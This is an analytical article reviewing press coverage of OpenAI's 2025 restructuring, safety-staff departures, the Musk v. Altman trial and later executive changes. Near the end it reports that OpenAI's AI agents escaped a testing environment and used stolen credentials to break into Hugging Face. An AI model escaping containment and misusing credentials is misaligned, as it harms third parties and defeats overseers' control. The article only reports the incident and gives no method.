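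The 12 former employees who asked in April to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit argued that the nonprofit's control was central to OpenAI's mission and that leaders had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere. Later that month, an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Its signers, who included former employees, legal scholars and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control, because the nonprofit existed to direct the development of AGI safely and could not buy back that power. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) counted the appeals from former staff and nonprofit leaders among the main obstacles OpenAI had not expected.

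The attorneys general mattered more than the other objectors because they could stop the plan. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states' attorneys general police the use of charitable assets. On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's board chairman, Bret Taylor, wrote that the company made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the two offices.

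The Verge's headline, *OpenAI abandons plans to become a for-profit company*, overstated the retreat. OpenAI dropped only the part of the plan that would have freed the business from its nonprofit. It still planned to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and give investors and employees ordinary stock. In a letter to staff published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but did not in a world with many strong competitors. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) was more exact about what he had gained and lost. Investors' returns would no longer be capped, and OpenAI could keep tens of billions of dollars that depended on a restructuring. Altman would not get independence from the board that had once fired him, though by then almost all of its members were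 new.

A new investment led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, also set a closer deadline, requiring OpenAI to finish restructuring by the end of 2025. If OpenAI missed it, SoftBank could reduce its contribution, according to a New York Times report cited in ProMarket's *OpenAI abandons move to for-profit status after backlash* (2025).

### The EyesOnOpenAI coalition on Decoder

The Verge's fullest coverage of the plan's critics was *The quest to keep OpenAI honest*, a Decoder episode published on September 4, 2025. Guest host Alex Heath interviewed Catherine Bracy, head of the advocacy group TechEquity, and Orson Aguilar, head of LatinoProsperity. Both helped run EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofit, labor and community organizations.

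Bracy began with why OpenAI had chosen to be a nonprofit. Altman had told her, in an interview for a book on venture capital, that he wanted to protect the technology from investors. He was running the startup investment firm Y Combinator when he helped found OpenAI, and he knew what investors would ask for. Her point is strong because Altman is now the one asking for the change.

The legal case rested on a California rule that a nonprofit may convert to a for-profit company but must leave the wealth it built as a charity in the charitable sector. Bracy pointed to health care companies that converted in the 1990s and left assets to endow three large foundations, including the California Endowment. She said she would "totally support" OpenAI converting on those terms, but she objected to a "Potemkin nonprofit" that kept nominal control while investors' returns went uncapped and the company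 moved toward a stock market listing.

The coalition wanted the nonprofit's board to actually govern the company according to its mission, and a separate, independent organization to own and distribute the charitable assets. Nobody expected that organization to receive OpenAI's whole value, then about $500 billion. But with a large endowment, it could pay for university research, publicly owned computing power and worker training, and try to influence the whole AI industry instead of depending on one company's success.

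Heath said he would play devil's advocate and asked whether OpenAI would have to start over if it had to leave its charitable assets behind. The nonprofit itself had held negligible assets when he last saw its tax filings, so nearly everything of value was in the business. His guests replied that the attorney general could negotiate a settlement that left OpenAI with a working company. Heath also warned that OpenAI was losing money and could not simply pay California billions of dollars. He said that handing over a large block of shares would dilute Microsoft and the other investors and might make the company stumble.

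The sharpest disagreement was over whether a nonprofit could control a company with ordinary shareholders. Heath recalled a call during the November 2023 crisis in which executives warned the directors that they were destroying the company, and one director answered that this could be in line with the mission. The guests agreed with the director, saying that a nonprofit's board owes its duty to the mission "even if that means taking the company to zero." Bracy could not see why SoftBank would invest on that basis. She suspected that someone had privately promised investors the nonprofit would never use its power, but offered no evidence. SoftBank might instead have judged that a board would almost never choose to destroy the company, especially after the previous board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive.

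Bracy and Aguilar both said they were not lawyers, and the episode would have benefited from a specialist in nonprofit law. They did correct one of Heath's mistakes. He thought OpenAI had kept the nonprofit in control because an advisory commission recommended it, but they told him the commission had reported after the decision. They were right, because Altman wrote in his letter of May 5 that he was still expecting the commission's recommendations.

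### Taylor's interview and the subpoenas

OpenAI declined to comment for the episode and referred Heath to Altman's letter from May. Heath told his audience that his interview with Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, would air the following week. That interview, *Sierra CEO Bret Taylor on why the AI bubble feels like the dotcom boom* (Heath, 2025), was an obvious chance for Taylor to answer the coalition, but Heath never asked him about the restructuring. They spoke at a live event in San Francisco, mostly about Sierra, Taylor's own AI company. The closest they came to the subject was a description of OpenAI as "a mission-driven company."

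Heath asked Taylor what AGI meant, saying that the view of OpenAI's chairman really mattered. Taylor answered that his definition had changed. He said AI had already passed the standard he would have used three years earlier, and he now looked for systems that match or exceed people in almost all areas of digital work and ideas. He added that his definition might change again, and Heath did not follow up. The nonprofit's board still decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, so its chairman was saying that the standard for a decision worth many billions of dollars to Microsoft kept changing.

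Taylor defended the restructuring in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), published on the day OpenAI completed the deal. He wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's shares will be worth and the more it can give away. Heath's guests had already rejected that reasoning in September. A nonprofit leader, they said, must sometimes turn down money to protect the mission, so a rising share price doesn't prove that the mission is doing well. The Verge's audience heard this objection at length but heard no response to it from anyone at OpenAI.

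As part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, asking about their funding and any links to him. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups, Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI also wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was behind it. Litigants normally ask about an opponent's funding, but messages about a state bill are much harder to connect to Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great."

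### The final structure

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Microsoft, which could have blocked the deal, ended up with 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to The Obsolete Newsletter's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* and The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

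| | Capped-profit structure, 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | Final form, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's board? | The nonprofit's board ran the company and chose its own members | OpenAI did not specify; shareholders normally elect a PBC's directors | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Are investors' returns capped? | Yes, at 100 times the investment for the first investors | No | No |
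| What does the nonprofit own? | The controlling entity, and all profits above the caps | A minority stake of unspecified size | About 26%, with a right to more at a valuation milestone |
| Who decides safety questions? | The nonprofit's board | The company, without nonprofit oversight | The company's board, subject to a Foundation committee that can halt a release |

An early version of The Verge's report, *OpenAI completed its for-profit restructuring — and struck a new deal with Microsoft*, explained that the attorneys general could have stopped the deal and that OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion from SoftBank if it missed the New Year's Eve deadline. It valued the nonprofit's stake at $130 billion in one paragraph and "up to $100 billion" in another. It also asked whether the nonprofit would keep control of the underlying technology, including any future AGI, and called the question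 "not fully answered."

Under terms that the attorneys general negotiated, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety or security questions. The terms also let the Foundation's safety committee require the company to reduce a risk or stop it from releasing a model. But the board lost its sole authority to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts now has to verify any such announcement, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

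The Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can remove them, whatever share of the stock it holds. The Fletcher School's article therefore confused ownership with control when it argued that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only 26% of the stock. A better reason to doubt the Foundation's independence is that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the directors who are supposed to restrain the company also run it.

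The nonprofit clearly gave up its claim to the largest profits. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the old caps let investors and employees take a total of $300 billion. If OpenAI earned $200 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure, but a 26% share would bring it $52 billion. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.7 trillion under the old structure, but a 26% share would bring it only $1.3 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse if AGI proves as valuable as the company's founders expected when they designed the caps.

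The coalition got about half of what it had asked for on Decoder. The nonprofit kept legal control, with safety rules that the December plan had lacked, but no independent organization took over the charitable assets. The Foundation committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning practical ways to reduce AI's risks. The resilience work is closer to what Leike had wanted than the charity work OpenAI had proposed ten months earlier.

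## Later exits, reorganizations and the Musk trial, November 2025 to December 2026

### Distressed users, advertising and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Field reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that Andrea Vallone had joined Anthropic's alignment team. Vallone had spent three years at OpenAI, where she built the "model policy" research team. Most recently, she had led research on how a model should respond to people who rely on it too much emotionally or show early signs of mental distress. She said this question had "almost no established precedents."

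Vallone's new boss was Jan Leike, the former Superalignment leader. Leike's team had to prepare for systems that did not exist yet, whereas Vallone had studied harm that was already happening, and researchers can observe how today's chatbots treat distressed users. Field wrote that some teenagers had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, that several families had sued, and that safeguards tend to break down in longer conversations. Vallone's problem is also hard, because a chatbot can do exactly what a lonely user asks, such as talking all night, and still leave that person worse off.

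Vallone did not criticize OpenAI or say why she was leaving in the LinkedIn posts Field quoted. But Field quoted Leike's 2024 complaint about "shiny products" right after naming him as Vallone's boss, so readers could easily assume that she left for the same reason.

The Verge covered the next few changes in quick posts, all based on news from elsewhere. Field, relying on posts on X, wrote that OpenAI had "poached" Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, the job of assessing whether models pose catastrophic risks. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and wrote that there was little time to prevent it. His hiring shows that safety specialists were moving in both directions between the two companies. Several founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's startup, also left together for OpenAI in early 2026. They included Barret Zoph, who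 had quit OpenAI on the same day as Murati in 2024.

In February, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, and Field mentioned this in one sentence. OpenAI reassigned the members within the company and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist." The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* later called the team Superalignment's successor. That is misleading, because Superalignment was a technical research group and Mission Alignment had a much vaguer task.

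Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left the same month and explained her "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT in an op-ed for The New York Times. Emma Roth's quick post for The Verge quoted Hitzig's main qualification, that "the real question is not ads or no ads," and that she thought OpenAI could keep the product widely available without manipulating its users. So she objected more to how OpenAI was introducing advertising than to advertising itself. Her concern overlaps with Vallone's research, because a person who depends emotionally on a chatbot may be easier to sell to.

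Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, announced her resignation on X in March, shortly after the company agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks. "This was about principle, not people," she wrote. Terrence O'Brien's quick post paraphrased her as saying that the contract did not do enough to protect Americans from warrantless surveillance. Her statement, which The Verge reproduced as a screenshot, is milder and does not mention the contract, though the timing makes it clear which deal she meant. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security but objected that OpenAI had decided too quickly, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got."

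Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's desire to prohibit domestic mass surveillance and keep humans responsible for the use of force. After a public backlash, he said he would add two sentences to it. Field noted that the new wording still included "consistent with applicable laws," and she argued in a longer article that the law did not offer the protection Altman claimed. In May, she interviewed Sarah Shoker, the former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, for a feature on AI in warfare. Shoker said she had met few people at OpenAI who studied the risks of autonomous weapons or of systems that advise commanders. That fits Kalinowski's complaint, since OpenAI would have had few specialists to do the deliberating. OpenAI did not respond to Field's request for comment.

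### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in spring 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had tricked him into giving OpenAI money and then abandoned its mission of benefiting humanity. He wanted the court to remove both men and to stop OpenAI from operating as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI called the case a "baseless and jealous bid to derail a competitor," as Field (2026) and Elizabeth Lopatto recorded on The Verge's page of trial updates. The page links to well over 100 items, most of them quick posts written from the courtroom. This was first-hand reporting, unlike most of the quick posts on resignations.

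OpenAI's lawyers relied heavily on the timeline. Altman testified that Musk had once pushed for Tesla to acquire OpenAI, and The Verge wrote that the two men appeared to have discussed a for-profit version of the company in detail. In old emails, Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has several children with Musk, mentioned a potential "conversion to for-profit." This evidence helped OpenAI because, if Musk knew about such plans early on, it is harder to believe that Altman and Brockman deceived him and more likely that he waited too long to sue.

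Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, attacked Altman's honesty. In a recorded deposition, Murati said that she could not trust Altman's words. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023, also gave depositions. When Altman took the stand, Molo asked him, "Do you always tell the truth?" This was some of the most interesting testimony about the firing, because people who had worked closely with Altman were speaking under oath. It was less helpful to Musk's case. A quick post during closing arguments complained that Molo had not "convincingly connected" the events of 2023 to his client's claims. That criticism seems right, since Altman could have misled his board in 2023 without having misled Musk, who left the board in 2018.

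The trial testimony on safety was mixed. Rosie Campbell, who had left OpenAI after it broke up the AGI Readiness team, testified during Musk's side of the case. One of The Verge's headlines about her was "I am having a hard time taking Rosie Campbell seriously," which gives the reporter's opinion of her but none of her testimony. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified that it had formally delayed model releases. This is some evidence that the company's safeguards have force, although delaying a release is a much milder step than refusing one.

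The Verge also reported from the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo had estimated that only about 16 people working on AGI safety remained. The two figures probably measure different things. Kokotajlo was counting specialists in the dangers of much more powerful future systems, while the 200 presumably include people who deal with fraud, self-harm and other misuse of current products.

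Achiam, whose job until February had been to keep OpenAI true to its mission, testified for the defense. He described a staff meeting before Musk's departure at which Musk seemed to want to "race towards AGI" and was worried that Google's DeepMind would get there first. Achiam challenged him, and Musk reacted angrily. This account weakened Musk's claim to be the defender of OpenAI's original caution.

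OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that the restructuring had allowed the OpenAI Foundation to do more work. Alex Heath had not asked him for this defense on Decoder. Molo asked Altman, who also sat on the nonprofit's board, whether he would ever fire himself as chief executive of the for-profit company.

The jury reached a unanimous verdict for OpenAI in May, after nearly a month of trial and a couple of hours of deliberation. Musk had brought his claims too late under the statute of limitations. According to the trial page, the jury dismissed "all charges," but Field wrote in June that a judge had dismissed the claims. Field's wording is better because this was a civil case and only judges dismiss lawsuits. The page, last updated on May 21, does not mention an appeal.

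Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The Verge titled its Decoder episode on the outcome *Musk v. Altman: Much ado about nothing*. The title fairly describes what Musk got from the case, but the trial had also put a lot of evidence about OpenAI's leaders on the public record, and other critics were already using it.

On May 6, during the trial, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the agreement that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition thought the trial evidence showed that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, which it said raised questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked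 the board. The press release does not quote the messages, so readers cannot judge the strength of that evidence from it.

The coalition wanted Bonta to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI went public, and to examine whether the Foundation was independent enough to protect them. It put those assets at a minimum of $180 billion, compared with the Foundation's stake of roughly $130 billion in October 2025. A higher share price would not settle the dispute. At $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation by June, an undiluted 26% stake is worth about $222 billion, which is still about $119 billion too little for someone who thinks the nonprofit deserved 40%. The verdict did not settle the dispute either, because Musk's delay in suing has no bearing on what the nonprofit was owed.

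### Brockman and the executive departures

In 2026, The Verge did more of its own reporting on OpenAI's executives than on the company's safety staff. In April, Field's *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* published the full text of an internal memo from Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and business. Simo was going on medical leave and leaving Brockman in charge of products. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Field that OpenAI had "a strong leadership team focused on our biggest priorities." On May 15, *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* cited another memo in reporting that Brockman was now officially in charge of products. He planned to merge ChatGPT with Codex, the company's coding tool.

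Field connected these events in August in The Verge's *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now*, then discussed her reporting in a Decoder episode, The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*. She argued that Brockman filled many of the gaps the departures left, until he was running most of the company's daily operations. She traced Altman's trust in him to November 2023, when Brockman quit within hours of Altman's firing. But she said "it's not like he had this master plan of amassing power."

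The host listed seven executives who had left since April. The Verge's own reporting on who took over their work gives a more uneven picture.

| Executive | Role | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of AGI deployment | Brockman took products; Jason Kwon, Sarah Friar and Denise Dresser took the business side |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer, then special projects | Dresser took most of his operating role in April |
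| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Brockman took some of her responsibilities |
| Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer | Gary Briggs, temporarily, reporting to Kwon |
| Srinivas Narayanan | Chief technology officer for business products | Not stated, though Brockman now runs that area |
| Kevin Weil | Vice president for science | Not stated |
| Bill Peebles | Head of Sora, the video generator | OpenAI had dropped Sora |

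Brockman gained from Simo's exit and, indirectly, from Lightcap's, because part of Lightcap's old job passed to Dresser and then to him. Rouch's exit did little for him, as Field acknowledged, and little of Sora remained for him to take over. Field overstated his control when she said that OpenAI had four arms and Brockman controlled all of them. Her own list of his responsibilities covers products, infrastructure, advertising and growth, but not research, which Mark Chen ran, or finance, which was Friar's job. It would be more accurate to say that Brockman came to control what OpenAI builds and sells.

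The departures had several causes. Simo and Rouch left for health reasons. Lightcap wanted to "start something new," according to Forlini (2026) in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. Field thought some executives might be cashing out before OpenAI listed its shares, and that not replacing them would cut costs. Her sources said turnover is normal before a listing, but losing so many senior people so quickly is not. Brockman told CNBC that OpenAI was "a very resilient organization" and that he and Altman were constants. Field replied that he mostly had to say this.

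Most important for safety research, Field said that researchers at OpenAI complain of getting too little computing power while product teams want all of it, and that Brockman would have to make hard choices between them. The Superalignment team had struggled to get its promised share under the earlier leadership. Researchers may be in an even weaker position with one person responsible for both the infrastructure and the products that compete for it, though neither Field nor the host gave an example of Brockman turning down a safety team.

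OpenAI had confidentially filed for its share listing on June 8, a week after Anthropic. Field reported that Friar, the chief financial officer, was said to be less eager than Altman to move quickly, because the company had missed revenue targets and might not be able to pay for all the computing power it had committed to buy. In September, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay the listing.

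### Safety staff after the Hugging Face break-in

None of the seven people on Decoder's list worked on safety, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, also left that summer. Wired first reported his departure. Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. He wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics cited by The Next Web responded that a safety team inside the research organization has less independence and less power to block a release.

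Safety staff who join a project early can change a model's design while that is still easy, but they may find it harder to oppose a launch if their boss is also responsible for getting the research done. The Foundation's safety committee can still stop a release under the October 2025 terms, though it depends on people lower down in the company to tell it when something is wrong.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of that month. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company had divided the team's work by subject, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. Nobody appeared to have lost their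 job. Achiam had also left OpenAI by then.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, adding that the leaders for each subject reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The outlet admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two sides mostly agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's answer weakens Constantin's claim that no single team "holds the whole picture," since Jain would be able to see all of it. But the spokesperson did not mention Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired only months earlier to lead preparedness.

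Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. OpenAI initially said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying the company's handling of their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests."

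Korbak said his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company also told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitments (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

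These accounts may contradict each other less than they seem to. A researcher could share too much with an outside evaluator while trying in good faith to help the investigation, and OpenAI could have a reasonable rule against it. To judge whether the punishment was fair, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how the company had treated similar cases. OpenAI has not explained either. Even if it was right about the rule, the firings could make other employees more cautious with METR, and an outside investigation is much less useful if interviewees are afraid to talk.

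David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time. Business Insider first reported his resignation, and Robinson explained it in The Atlantic on October 3. He had been at the company for three and a half years and thought its "culture is broken." *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarized his proposal that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants. There was no reported link between his exit and the three dismissals.

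Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures." He also wrote that the failures grow as systems become more capable. Robinson's objection goes further than Leike's, because more staff and more chips would not fix a method that depends on failures happening first.

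The best argument for iterative deployment is that real users find problems no laboratory would think to test for. That argument is good for a chatbot whose mistakes are small and easy to correct, but much weaker for agents that can break into another company's servers. The Hugging Face break-in also began during a test, before OpenAI had released the model, so slower launches alone would not have prevented it. Stricter containment during testing might have, which makes the comparison with nuclear plants more apt. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That does not really answer Robinson, who never denied that OpenAI improves its safeguards after a failure.
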